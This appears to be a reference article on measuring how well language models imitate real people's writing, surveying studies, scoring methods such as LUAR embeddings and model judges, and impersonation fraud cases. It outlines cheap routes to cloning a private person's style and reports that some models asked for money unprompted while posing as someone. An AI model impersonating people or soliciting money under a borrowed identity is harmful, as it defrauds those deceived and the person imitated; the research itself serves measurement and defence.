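# Measuring and limiting how well language models imitate specific real people

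## What it means for a language model to imitate a real person

A language model is a computer program that writes text on request, and it can be asked to write as a particular person, such as a novelist, a colleague or a pseudonymous Reddit user. The *target* is the real person whose writing, knowledge or choices the model should reproduce. *Imitation* means producing text or answers meant to resemble the target's, with or without intent to deceive. *Impersonation* is imitation presented so that someone may believe it comes from the target. For example, a paragraph in the style of a living novelist that a student hands in for a writing class is an imitation, but emailing the same paragraph to the novelist's publisher under the novelist's name would be impersonation.

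### Style, knowledge, opinions and conversation

A model can imitate at least four things about a person. Writing style covers vocabulary, sentence length, punctuation and habits such as typing everything in lowercase. Personal knowledge covers what the person knows and remembers, and also what they don't know, since a model imitating a friend exposes the imitation if it shows expertise in tax law that the friend lacks. Opinions and choices are the answers the person would give in a survey or the option they would pick in a shop. Behaviour in live conversation includes how the person teases, disagrees, dodges questions and loses interest.

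Suppose Marta, a veterinary nurse, texts in lowercase, gave up on horror films years ago and argues with everyone she likes. A friend asks her what they should watch on Friday. One model answers "anything scary, you pick", which sounds like Marta but gets her taste wrong. Another replies in two well-formed sentences that Marta would enjoy a documentary like the one about octopuses that she watched with her sister in March. The preference and the memory are right, but Marta never writes like that. A third model could tick nearly the same boxes as Marta on a questionnaire about films without writing anything. Any of the three might still fail to imitate her when the friend says her taste is terrible, because Marta would argue back and a chatbot may well agree.

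A model can imitate some aspects of a person better than others. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had people chat with two hidden participants, guess which one was a person they knew, and explain their guess. The players cited style, personality and biographical facts. Most groups relied on word choice, typing habits such as emoji and typos, and signs of how diligent or outgoing the writer was. The researchers then built an imitation of the study's lead author and tested it on his friends. Some of them found the style overdone, with too many emoji and the same greeting repeated three times. The imitation also ignored a mention of New Orleans, where one friend had been with him for a bachelor party, and an insult that the real man would have answered. These remarks come from twenty friends of one man, so they illustrate the differences between aspects of imitation but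 don't measure them.

Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, tried to separate style from knowledge by choice of topic. Discussing whether pineapple belongs on pizza takes little personal knowledge, while discussing a favourite holiday takes a lot. The separation is imperfect, as they acknowledge, because people who know each other bring up shared history whatever the topic. One person can also have several styles. When Wellyanto and colleagues gave an early version of their system only the lead author's WhatsApp messages, mostly to family, it was polite and reserved. A version that used only his Tinder messages was aggressively flirtatious.

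### Where a model's information about the target comes from

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the model predicts each next word or word fragment in text from websites, books and other sources, using the words before it, and software adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. After release, a user steers the model with a prompt, which is the text it receives before it starts writing. The prompt does not change the weights.

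Any information a model has about Marta is either in its weights or in its prompt. Web search results count as part of the prompt because the software pastes them in. Memorization is the storage in a model's weights of text or facts from its training data that can later influence or reappear in its output. A model may have memorized a passage word for word, or only a general sense of a person's style and subjects.

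### Four routes to an imitation

Name-only prompting gives the model the target's name or username and no writing samples, so the model must rely on its training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tried this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They gave it the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts, each with a forum, and asked for two comments in each user's style. They then showed the comments to the same model and asked who had written them. For 166 of the accounts, the model had both rated the user as familiar and recognised the user's genuine comments, and it named the target from at least one imitation for 74 of these (45%). It named none of the targets for the 149 accounts that it had neither rated as familiar nor recognised. The result is good evidence that the model's weights hold something distinctive about some users. It is weak evidence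 that the imitations would fool a friend, because the same model wrote and judged them and no human reader took part.

Few-shot prompting puts a few samples of the target's writing in the prompt and asks for more of the same, without changing the model. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) studied this method because they expect wrongdoers to favour cheap methods that need little expertise. Its weakness is that a few samples can leave out things that are characteristic of the target. Ten of Marta's texts would show that she writes in lowercase, but they might not mention films.

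Retrieval fills that gap by finding relevant passages in the target's messages or documents and adding them to the prompt. In Wellyanto and colleagues' system, software split the lead author's message archive into chunks of 500 word fragments and indexed them by meaning. Each time someone wrote in the chat, the software fetched the 50 chunks closest to the conversation so far. It added these to the prompt, along with the results of a personality test, a description of his writing habits and a 2,400-word autobiography. A commercial model then wrote the reply, without any extra training.

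Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further, here on the target's own texts. Shi and colleagues split message histories into conversations and paired each stretch of conversation with the target's actual reply, so that the model learned to produce such replies. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, and found that the model jumped at random between topics less often than it did after full retraining.

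The routes capture different things. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several set-ups using about ten years of one volunteer's private messages. Asked about films, the fine-tuned model gave a short, casual answer in the volunteer's manner, naming mysteries and science fiction. The model with retrieval named *The Lord of the Rings* but sounded less like a particular person. The model with both methods gave a brief, specific answer: "Mostly sci-fi, like Interstellar." Across the study's questions, fine-tuning helped most with everyday chat and retrieval with opinions and preferences, which is roughly the difference between the first two Martas. These results come from one volunteer and one small model, so the pattern may change with a stronger model.

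| Route | Data about the target | Skill | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-only prompting | None from the user, but the target must have left enough public text before training | Typing a request | The price of a chatbot reply |
| Few-shot prompting | A handful of samples; Shi and colleagues used 15 to 38 messages | Choosing samples and pasting them in | The price of a slightly longer request |
| Retrieval | A searchable archive; Wellyanto and colleagues had 434,085 messages | Exporting and cleaning messages, some programming | 3.9 cents per call to the model, in the same study |
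| Fine-tuning | Many real replies in context; Shi and colleagues started from 500 examples | Preparing data and running a training job | Under $5 of computing, in the same study |

Retrieval requires less and less skill. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's old texts in Apple Messages, draft replies and send them. Sataua (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the person who installs the plugin has to approve the access, but the other people in those conversations do not. Such a search tool falls short of a clone, but it removes the need for the exporting and indexing that Wellyanto and colleagues had to do themselves.

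Other projects condense a person into reusable files in advance. *When Agents Learn to Be You* describes these files, called "persona skills", which summarize someone's past interactions for other AI systems to load. Each file gathers details that were scattered over years of messages, and anyone who has it can take those details elsewhere. An open-source project of this type went viral in China in spring 2026. According to Jiang in *Colleague Skill*, the project's makers promised to distil ordinary co-workers, Steve Jobs and the Buddha.

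### Famous, prolific and private targets

Imitating Jobs is a very different problem from imitating an office colleague, because a model has usually seen a great deal of text by and about famous writers and public figures. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, recently published stories without their authors' names. It named the writer of all 15 stories by authors with more than a million ratings on the book site Goodreads. Recognising a writer is a different task from writing like one, but both draw on the same memorized text. A tester who puts three pages by such an author in a prompt and gets a good pastiche therefore cannot assume that the model learned the style from those pages.

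People with a large online record form another group, and most of them are not famous. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the previous year, and 2% of comments by users with no recent activity there. Prompting a model with only a name can work for the heavy posters. But hardly anyone could list these people, so a developer's rule against imitating public figures would probably not cover them.

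A model's weights hold little or nothing about a private person like Marta, who is known only through her messages, so an imitation of her is only as good as the material somebody supplies. Keeping personal data out of training does not help her much if her ex-boyfriend uploads four years of chats. Testing the imitation is also harder, because only Marta and people who know her can judge whether an answer is right. In Guo and colleagues' study, strangers were much easier to fool than acquaintances. Legal rights over the commercial use of a name fit her case less naturally, because her name isn't used to sell anything.

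One person can belong to more than one group. A novelist's books are in the training data but her texts to her children probably are not, so a model might write a passable chapter in her style but an unconvincing birthday message from her to one of them.

### Why researchers measure imitation

Fraud is the most obvious reason to limit this kind of imitation. Gupta and Ishihara describe scam messages written in the style of a manager or relative, and also false attribution, in which someone circulates invented statements in a victim's style and leaves the victim to answer for them. Forensic linguists were studying text messages that criminals had sent in their victims' names well before chatbots existed, but language models make such impersonation easier.

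In the best-documented recent case of harm, the damage seems to have come from the victim's personal details, not from imitation of her style. In July 2025 a federal judge in Boston sentenced James Florence Jr. to nine years in prison after he pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and possessing child pornography. He had harassed more than a dozen women over 16 years. According to *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, he used one woman's name, image and personal details to program at least three chatbots. They held sexually explicit conversations with strangers on several platforms and disclosed how to contact or find her. The office's earlier announcement, *Plymouth Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to a Decade Long Cyberstalking Campaign*, mentions conversations by text or voice. Prosecutors described no attempt to copy how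 she wrote, and the strangers had no way to check whether the chatbots wrote like her.

*Digging into an AI-enabled author scam* (Poldrack, 2026) describes a milder case from October 2026 that supports the same conclusion. Someone posing as the bestselling author David Epstein emailed Poldrack to praise his book. Poldrack replied in earnest at first, then grew suspicious and asked Epstein's office, which confirmed that the emails were not from Epstein and that many other authors had received similar ones. The emails appeared to come from a language model. Epstein's name and some flattery were enough to get a reply, even though the emails contained nothing that only Epstein could have written and did not mention his own work or any story he had reported.

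In other cases, the target wants to be imitated. A model that writes like its user can draft email. Researchers build digital twins, models set up with one person's data to answer new questions as that person would, and hope to run surveys on them. Some people may want to leave behind an archive that their grandchildren can talk to. *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (City News Service, 2026) describes a gaming company in Shandong, China, that replaced a departing personnel specialist with a system trained on her chat logs and work documents. She had agreed to it and found it "kind of fun". The system answers routine questions and drafts meeting invitations, and a former colleague called it "a bit dumb". Her agreement could not cover the people she had chatted with. Wellyanto and colleagues faced the same problem on a larger scale, because the lead author's archive included 2,949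 people who had never explicitly consented.

The quality of an imitation thus poorly predicts how people use it. The clone in Shandong had the richest material and the most harmless use, while the fake Epstein got his reply though he barely resembled the man. The same system can also serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Shi and colleagues found that many models refused a direct request to solicit money while posing as someone, but some asked for money unprompted once the researchers gave them a payment account handle.

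Tests of ability can overestimate or underestimate harm. A model that does well in a study may never have a user who wants to deceive anyone. But judges in a study are told to look for a fake, while Wellyanto and colleagues point out that people in ordinary conversation tend to believe that others are who they say they are. An imitation that close friends catch in a study might therefore go unnoticed in a busy inbox.

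## Scoring an imitation of someone's writing style

Researchers score a language model's imitation of a person's writing by checking whether it is closer to that person's own writing than a stranger's text would be. Forensic linguists make much the same comparison in criminal cases when a text's authorship is in doubt.

### Imitated messages in criminal cases

Danielle Jones, aged 15, disappeared in Britain in June 2001. Within hours, her uncle, Stuart Campbell, used her phone to send himself two text messages to mislead the police, according to Times Higher Education's *How text messages can betray criminals* (2006). The linguist Malcolm Coulthard showed that Danielle was unlikely to have written them, and a jury convicted Campbell of her murder in 2002.

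The case of Jenny Nicholl, who disappeared in 2005, illustrates Coulthard's method. Grant's *Txt 4n6* reprints eleven messages by Nicholl, seven by her lover, David Hodgson, and four disputed ones from her phone. Coulthard found nine features that separated the two writers. For example, Nicholl wrote "im" and left no space after the figure 2, as in "go2shop", while Hodgson wrote "i am" and "meself", which also appear in the disputed messages. At Hodgson's trial, which ended in his conviction, Coulthard testified that the disputed messages did not fit Nicholl's style and were compatible with Hodgson's, but that Hodgson was only one of a group of possible authors.

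Grant later quantified the comparison by recording which of the features each message contained, then dividing the number that two messages shared by the number that appeared in either. This ratio, called the Jaccard coefficient, runs from 0 to 1. Pairs of Nicholl's own messages averaged 0.23 and pairs of Hodgson's averaged 0.11, while every pair that mixed the two writers scored 0. The disputed messages were significantly less similar to Nicholl's messages than hers were to one another, but not significantly less similar to Hodgson's than his were to one another.

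A similarity of 0.23 out of 1 is high for texts this short, but we can tell this only by comparing it with the 0 for the mixed pairs. Grant points out that the 0 is partly an artefact, because Coulthard had picked the features for how well they distinguished these two people.

### Turning a style into numbers

Picking features by hand suits a case with two suspects, but for thousands of generated texts, researchers mostly use a style embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues, 2023) describes how such a network is usually trained on pairs of texts. Training adjusts the network so that the two lists move closer together when the same person wrote both texts and farther apart when different people did. Researchers can interpret the distances between lists but not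 the individual numbers, which don't correspond to recognizable features such as a fondness for commas.

Most of the studies below use a network called LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations). One version was trained on more than 300 million Reddit comments by a million users, according to *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024). LUAR can embed texts by people outside its training data, so a tester does not have to retrain it for each new target.

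The usual distance between two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine distance:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but these examples use two. For *a* = (3, 4) and *b* = (4, 3), *a* · *b* is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), *a* · *b* is 0, so the distance is 1. Some studies report the fraction itself, called cosine similarity, where a higher score means a closer match.

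In a full test, the tester chooses authors with enough writing, holds out a topic from each author's samples, and has the model write about that topic in the author's style. The tester then embeds the result, compares it with the author's real texts, and checks whether the model copied from the samples. The held-out topic matters because people return to their favourite subjects, and the embedding network may rate two texts as similar partly because both are about espresso machines.

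### Setting a threshold from human pairs

Gupta and Ishihara started with human writing only, using Amazon reviews of about 700 words each by 2,144 people. Each person had written at least six reviews, each in a different product category, so two reviews by one person could not match merely because they covered the same kind of product. The researchers drew two reviews per person at random, which gave 2,144 same-author pairs, and assembled an equal number of different-author pairs. They repeated this ten times and compared six embedding networks.

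The Reddit-trained version of LUAR described above separated the pairs best. Given a random same-author pair and a random different-author pair, it placed the same-author pair closer together about 96% of the time. The mean distance was 0.1967 for same-author pairs and 0.3713 for different-author pairs, and a threshold of 0.2648 best separated the two groups. An imitation counts as successful if its distance from the target's reviews is below that threshold.

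The two groups overlap, so a few same-author pairs fail the test and a few different-author pairs pass it. The threshold is also valid only for one network and one kind of text. On the same reviews, the other five networks had thresholds between 0.1212 and 0.3998. Methods of setting the threshold also vary. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* uses the median of all pairwise distances in the training data, which makes sense if about half the pairs come from the same author. A distance of 0.25 therefore can't show how good an imitation is unless the reader also knows the threshold for that network and kind of text, and how it was set.

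### One hundred reviewers and six models

Gupta and Ishihara picked the 100 of their 2,144 reviewers whose own reviews were most alike, because an erratic writer gives a model no clear style to imitate. They kept each reviewer's six most typical reviews and split these at random into two sets of three. A model received one set, roughly 2,100 words, and had to write a review of 600 to 900 words about a category that none of the three covered. The short prompt only asked the model to learn the person's style. The long one also listed things to imitate, such as sentence rhythm and vocabulary, and told the model not to copy sentences or phrases.

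Each model wrote four reviews per target, one for each combination of two sample sets and two prompts. This produced 400 reviews per model and 2,400 across the six models. Because length can affect an embedding, the researchers cut overlong outputs to the length of the human reviews. They then measured each output's distance from its three samples.

| Model | Mean distance, short prompt | Mean distance, long prompt | Success rate | Exact sentence matches, short / long prompt |
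|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.3052 | 0.2955 | 32.5% | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.3845 | 0.3695 | 2.5% | 11 / 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.4470 | 0.5323 | 1.5% | 38 / 2 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.4484 | 0.4495 | 0% | 2 / 3 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.4661 | 0.4505 | 0% | 13 / 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.4874 | 0.4797 | 0% | 34 / 47 |

The researchers tested these models in December 2025 and January 2026. Newer models have since superseded all six, so the success rates are about a year old and probably understate what current models can do.

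The distances are easier to read as a share of the gap between a stranger and the target. The share is 0 for an imitation as far from the target's reviews as an average stranger's review, and 1 for an imitation as close as another review by the same person:

share of gap closed = (0.3713 − *d*) / (0.3713 − 0.1967)

This calculation is this reference's own and does not appear in the paper. Averaged over both prompts, Gemini's distance was 0.3003, which gives 0.0710 / 0.1746, or 41%. Claude's was 0.3770, which gives −3%, meaning its imitations were on average slightly farther from the target's reviews than a random other customer's review would have been.

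Even 41% is too high, because 0.1967 describes ordinary reviewers and these 100 were unusually consistent. Their six chosen reviews were only 0.1313 apart on average, and using that number instead lowers Gemini's share to 0.0710 / 0.2400, or 30%. The fair figure is probably between 30% and 41%, because a person's six most typical reviews are more like each other than a new review would be like them.

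The choice of authors also affects how to interpret the success rate. Gupta and Ishihara kept only people whose reviews all lay within 0.2648 of one another, so any two genuine reviews by one of these 100 people pass the test by construction, which makes the human rate 100%, compared with Gemini's 32.5%.

### Checking for copying

A model can lower its embedding distance from the target by copying parts of the samples, because an embedding does not distinguish a new sentence in the target's style from one the target wrote. Gupta and Ishihara checked for this by counting the sentences that appeared word for word in both a generated review and its samples.

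People repeat themselves, so this count needs a human baseline as well. When the researchers compared each person's first three reviews with their other three, they found 58 identical sentences across the 100 reviewers. Gemini's reviews contained 743 matches under the short prompt and 690 under the long one, at least eleven times as many. Some were stock phrases such as "happy with this purchase I would buy this again". In other cases Gemini changed only the product, turning a reviewer's "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" into "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part".

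The researchers also measured partial copying, using the Jaccard coefficient on three-word sequences. They took the highest-scoring sentence pair for each author and averaged these scores. The average was 0.33 when they compared a person's own reviews with each other, and more than 0.90 for Gemini. Telling the models not to copy made little difference to Gemini, but it cut exact matches from 38 to 2 for Grok and from 13 to 1 for GPT 5.2 Pro.

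Gemini's first place is therefore weak evidence that it had learned anyone's style. Gupta and Ishihara conclude that reuse largely drove its score, but they did not rescore its reviews without the copied sentences, so we don't know how many of its successes depended on them. Copying might be enough for a swindler, since a victim's real phrases could work just as well in a fake email. But copied phrases are only useful where they fit, so a model that depends on them may do badly when the message is about something new.

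Claude looks better after this check, though a success rate of 2.5% is still very low. Like every model except Gemini, it copied fewer sentences than the reviewers repeated from their own work. Less copying isn't always better, because people have pet phrases, and a model that never reuses them leaves out part of their style. A good imitation should score near the human baseline for repetition.

This check covers only the samples in the prompt. A model could also reproduce text by the target that it memorized in training, and detecting this takes other methods.

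### Which reviewers were easier to imitate

The models generally imitated consistent writers more closely. For each model, Gupta and Ishihara ranked the 100 reviewers by how much their own reviews varied and by how much the imitations differed from those reviews. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. It was 0.66 for Gemini, 0.51 for Claude and between 0.38 and 0.45 for Grok and the two GPT models. For DeepSeek it was 0.23, which was not statistically significant.

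Part of this result may come from the geometry of the embedding. If a person's reviews are widely scattered, any new text will be farther from them on average, even one in the middle of the scatter. When Gupta and Ishihara tested the effect of topic, they guarded against a similar problem by measuring topic with other tools, but they measured consistency with the same embedding that scored the imitations. However, all 100 reviewers were already consistent, which usually makes a correlation harder to find.

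Reviewers with an unusual style, meaning those far from everyone else in the embedding, were not reliably easier or harder to imitate for any of the six models. A person like Marta, the nurse who always texts in lowercase, would be easy to imitate because she is consistent, even if half her friends text in lowercase too. Topic similarity helped only Gemini, which fits with its copying, since old sentences are easier to reuse when the new product resembles the old ones.

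### Ceilings and floors

The calculation above used the mean distances between human texts to set two reference scores, one for a perfect imitation and one for a stranger's writing. Researchers call these the ceiling and the floor, and finding them is called calibration. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (Sawant, 2026), a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, is built around these two scores.

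The targets were 50 bloggers who wrote between 1999 and 2004. The open model Qwen 3 32B wrote five posts per blogger under each of four methods, for a total of 1,000 posts. The first method, a control, gave Qwen a neutral summary of what a real post was about and no information about the blogger. The second added five of the blogger's posts. In the third, a model first wrote a profile of the blogger's style, and Qwen worked from that profile without seeing any posts. The fourth gave Qwen the blogger's posts, posts by other people whose style it should avoid, and figures such as average sentence length.

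When Sawant used the first sentence of the real post as the prompt, a model acting as judge thought that the control's posts could be by the target 50% of the time. With neutral summaries, this fell to 22%. The rate was higher with first sentences because they brought the blogger's vocabulary and punctuation into the test.

Sawant scored the posts with LUAR, a count of common words, and the judge model. Real posts were scored the same way to get the ceiling and floor. Higher scores are better in every column.

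| Text compared with the target's posts | LUAR similarity | Function-word similarity | Style traits matched | Judged same author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no information on the target | 0.484 | 0.741 | 0.384 | 22% |
| Five posts as samples | 0.508 | 0.749 | 0.433 | 31% |
| Style profile only | 0.502 | 0.761 | 0.542 | 29% |
| Samples, contrasts and figures | 0.494 | 0.752 | 0.447 | 36% |
| Other posts by the target (ceiling) | 0.756 | 0.742 | 0.427 | 30% |
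| Posts by other bloggers (floor) | 0.626 | 0.695 | 0.390 | 7% |

On LUAR, all four methods scored below the floor of 0.626, the average score for two unrelated bloggers. The best method, with five samples, scored 0.508. The share of the gap closed is therefore −91%, again by this reference's arithmetic. The result is not specific to Qwen, since five of the six models in Gupta and Ishihara's study also averaged farther from their targets than strangers did.

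The samples moved Qwen's style in the right direction, but not close to the bloggers' own. When Sawant compared Qwen's posts with one another, LUAR scored posts imitating the same blogger as more similar (0.932) than posts imitating different bloggers (0.858). Both figures are far above the similarity between Qwen's posts and anything the bloggers wrote.

The ceiling and floor also depend on how much text goes into each comparison. The LUAR scores in the table come from five posts at a time. *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026), a longer version of the study, also scores single posts, which lowers the floor from 0.626 to 0.398. The methods still score below the floor, at 0.345 to 0.368, but comparing a five-post score of 0.50 with the single-post floor would wrongly suggest success. More text also makes the test more reliable. Given a random same-author pair and a random different-author pair,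 LUAR ranked the same-author pair as more similar 76% of the time with single posts and 96% with five.

### How embeddings can mislead

Embeddings pick up topic as well as style. Wang and colleagues trained LUAR-type networks on text in which they had masked the nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which made up nearly half of all the words. In most cases the networks were only slightly worse at finding other texts by the same author, so they must have relied mainly on something other than subject matter. The researchers still think the networks pick up some topic information. Similarly, *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024) reports that distances in a LUAR-based network correlated with differences in topic, and more strongly with differences in style.

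A harder problem is that an embedding's score may depend on whether a machine wrote the text. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrite texts in the styles of people from collections of emails, text messages and tweets. Six authorship verification methods mostly rejected the results. LUAR rejected the imitations more reliably than genuine texts by other people. On the emails, its rejection rate was 69% higher than its usual rate. If LUAR measured only closeness to the target's style, it should have rejected imitations less often than emails by other people.

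Zeng and Nini found that GPT-4o's texts had a more varied vocabulary and less repetition than human writing, and they suspect that LUAR was partly detecting this. Sawant disputes that LUAR is only a machine detector, because such a detector could not have told Qwen's targets apart. Both can be right, since the score could reflect both machine style and the target's style. *PersonalBench* acknowledges that the bloggers' case is further complicated because the real posts were spontaneous, while Qwen wrote its posts to order from a summary. Neither study asked human writers to attempt the same imitations. Writing to order from a summary would be a likely cause of the low scores if people's attempts also fell below the floor, and machine style would be a likely cause if their attempts landed near it.

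The choice of network matters too. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 ways of representing a text and found that none was best at everything. LUAR, which was made by a team Rivera Soto led, was best at finding an author's other texts in a large pool, while a network called StyleDistance was much better at recognizing style when the topic was misleading. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026), StyleDistance separated 30 students' posts best, but a network trained on meaning also did fairly well, which the study attributes to what the students wrote about. A tester therefore has to try networks on pairs of human-written texts of the same kind as those being scored, as Gupta and Ishihara did.

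### How word counts can mislead

Function words are the small grammatical words, such as "the", "of" and "but", that everyone uses whatever the subject. Linguists have long counted them to identify authors, and unlike an embedding, a count is easy to explain to a court. In Sawant's study, however, the count was nearly useless. The target's own posts scored 0.742 and other bloggers' posts scored 0.695. The control model was given no information about the target but scored 0.741, so by this measure it imitated the target almost perfectly. Sawant attributes this to language models using function words in roughly average proportions, which are close to everyone's.

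Counting how often a writer uses a stylistic feature can miss differences in how they use it. Zeng and Nini describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who killed his wife, Debbie, and sent her family and friends emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. A count of semicolons would have made his emails look more like hers, but the linguists on the case saw that the two used semicolons for different grammatical purposes.

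Methods that use the order of words and punctuation do better than plain counts. LambdaG, one of Zeng and Nini's six methods, hides the content words and models which function words and punctuation marks tend to follow which in a person's writing. It rejected most of GPT-4o's imitations, though slightly less reliably than it rejected other people's texts.

Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier to tell whether a review came from a human or from one of the six models. Using counts of all words, not just function words, it was right 87% of the time, as often as with LUAR embeddings. But the list of most useful words contains "don't", "I've" and "it's" twice each. The most likely reason is that some texts had straight apostrophes and others had curly ones. If so, part of what looks like a model's style is typography, which an imitator could fix with find-and-replace.

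### How model judges can mislead

A language model can also act as the judge and give reasons that people can read. Sawant's judge, GLM-4, read ten of a blogger's posts, wrote down five traits as yes-or-no questions, and checked each imitation against them. The style-profile method beat the other methods by a wide margin, with 54% of traits present, but the blogger's own posts had only 43%. An imitation cannot be more like the target than the target is, so the judge must have been measuring something other than likeness. Sawant attributes the result to circularity. A language model produced both the profile and the questions by picking out the most noticeable habits in the samples, and the imitation then showed those habits more consistently than the blogger did. As with Coulthard's score of 0, the choice of features determined the result.

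The traits were also unstable. When the judge listed the same blogger's traits three times, the lists had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.22. Asking the judge directly whether one person could have written both texts worked somewhat better. It answered yes for 30% of genuine pairs and 7% of pairs by different people. But it also answered yes for 36% of imitations by the fourth method, and a judge that rejects 70% of genuine pairs is a poor guide to finer distinctions.

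Whether a judge or an embedding is more accurate can depend on the genre. In *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, Abbas (2025) gave GPT-4o the start of a text and two continuations, and asked which one the human author had written. When GPT-4o had also written the false continuation, the judge was right 68% of the time and a style embedding 82%. The judge did better than the embedding on fiction (96% against 70%), but on podcast transcripts it scored 33%, which is below chance, while the embedding scored 100%. The judge's overall score rose to 85% when a Llama model had written the false continuation, so a judge may be a bad choice for grading its own model's work.

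Researchers disagree about whether to combine measures that fail in different ways. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) recommends combining them, after finding that combinations beat each individual measure across eight writing tasks. Sawant, whose three measures were almost completely uncorrelated, argues that such disagreement is a sign that some of them are broken, and that averaging would hide it. The two positions are compatible if each measure must first distinguish pairs of human texts by the same author from pairs by different authors. LUAR meets that condition on the blogs, and function words barely do. The trait score gave strangers 0.390 and the real author 0.427, so including it in an average would mostly add noise.

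## What makes a style imitation succeed or fail

Prompting a language model to write like a particular person involves choosing the genre, the writing samples and their number, the wording of the prompt, the model, and whether to fine-tune it. Genre and fine-tuning have changed the results much more than prompt wording. Studies seem to disagree about how much samples help, mostly because they start from different baselines.

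### Genre

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested imitations of about 400 ordinary authors: 50 journalists, 150 employees of the energy company Enron, 100 bloggers and 100 Reddit users. GPT-4.1 summarized each of roughly 40,000 texts by these people. Six models from 2024 and 2025 then wrote a new text from each summary, with five random samples of the author's other writing in the prompt. Four of the models also wrote from the summaries alone, as a baseline.

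The researchers used a verification network to judge whether the new text and the real one had the same author, and an attribution network to list the five most likely authors from all the candidates in that genre. They also compared each text with a statistical profile of the author's style and ran it through GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text.

| Genre | Verified as the author's, no samples | Verified, five samples | Author in top five, no samples (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | Author in top five, five samples (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
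|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93–94% | 95–97% | 88% | 92% |
| Emails | 85–86% | 96–97% | 29% | 60% |
| Reddit | 49–57% | 56–66% | 19% | 36% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% | 20% | 44% |

The verification ranges cover the four models that wrote both with and without samples.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can approximate a person's style in news and email but struggle with blogs and forums. The news result is much less impressive when compared with the baseline. A model that had seen no samples of a journalist's work passed as that journalist at least 93% of the time, and adding samples raised the rate by only 2 to 4 percentage points. The summary it was given probably accounts for most of that success, since the verification network was comparing two articles about the same events. The researchers also suggest that the journalists were easy to identify because they covered different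 subjects.

Samples improved imitations of email by about 11 points and of blogs by 7 to 11. So the models may have learned about as much from a blogger's samples as from an Enron employee's, but started much farther from the blogger's style. The verification network judged 91% of human-written blog pairs correctly, so its rejection of about four in five blog imitations reflects a real failure to imitate.

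### How many samples

Extra writing samples added little beyond the first few. When Wang and colleagues varied the number from two to ten, the scores hardly changed. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested up to 20 excerpts per author and reports the best results with five.

Jemama and Kumar (2025) seem to contradict this in *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, where they report that samples made imitation up to 23.5 times as successful. They tested five open models, the newest from 2025, on academic essays by 1,000 people. The 23.5 figure comes from Llama 4 Scout, which passed their verification test 4.2% of the time without samples, 67.6% with one paragraph by the target, and 98.8% with two.

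The baselines explain much of the difference. In Wang and colleagues' study, a model without samples still had a summary of what the target had written. In Jemama and Kumar's study, the model without samples had only statistics about the target's writing, such as punctuation ratios and common word pairs, and could write about anything. Its essays had little in common with the target's in style or subject, so they almost always failed. Dividing by such a low success rate gives a huge multiple, while a baseline of 93%, as in the news test, cannot even double.

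The two verification tests also differ. Jemama and Kumar's test may partly detect whether two passages come from the same essay, because its "same author" examples were the first and last 500 words of a single essay. When they gave the models one paragraph, they told them to pick a new topic, which should limit the problem, but they did not measure how different the topics were. The problem is worse in their completion test, where a model received half an essay and wrote the rest, because a continuation naturally keeps to the same subject. Four of the five models passed that test at least 99% of the time.

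Both studies can be right because success rises steeply with the first sample or two and then levels off, and Wang and colleagues' comparison of sample numbers began at two. An impersonator who prompts a model with a handful of someone's emails may therefore gain little from adding more.

### Which samples

In Wang and colleagues' study, models imitated people less well when given writing samples on a similar topic to the new text than when given random samples. On average across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, the real author appeared in the top five for 69% of emails with random samples and 36% with similar-topic samples. For blogs, the figures were 44% and 22%. The researchers suspect that samples on a single topic show too little of a person's range.

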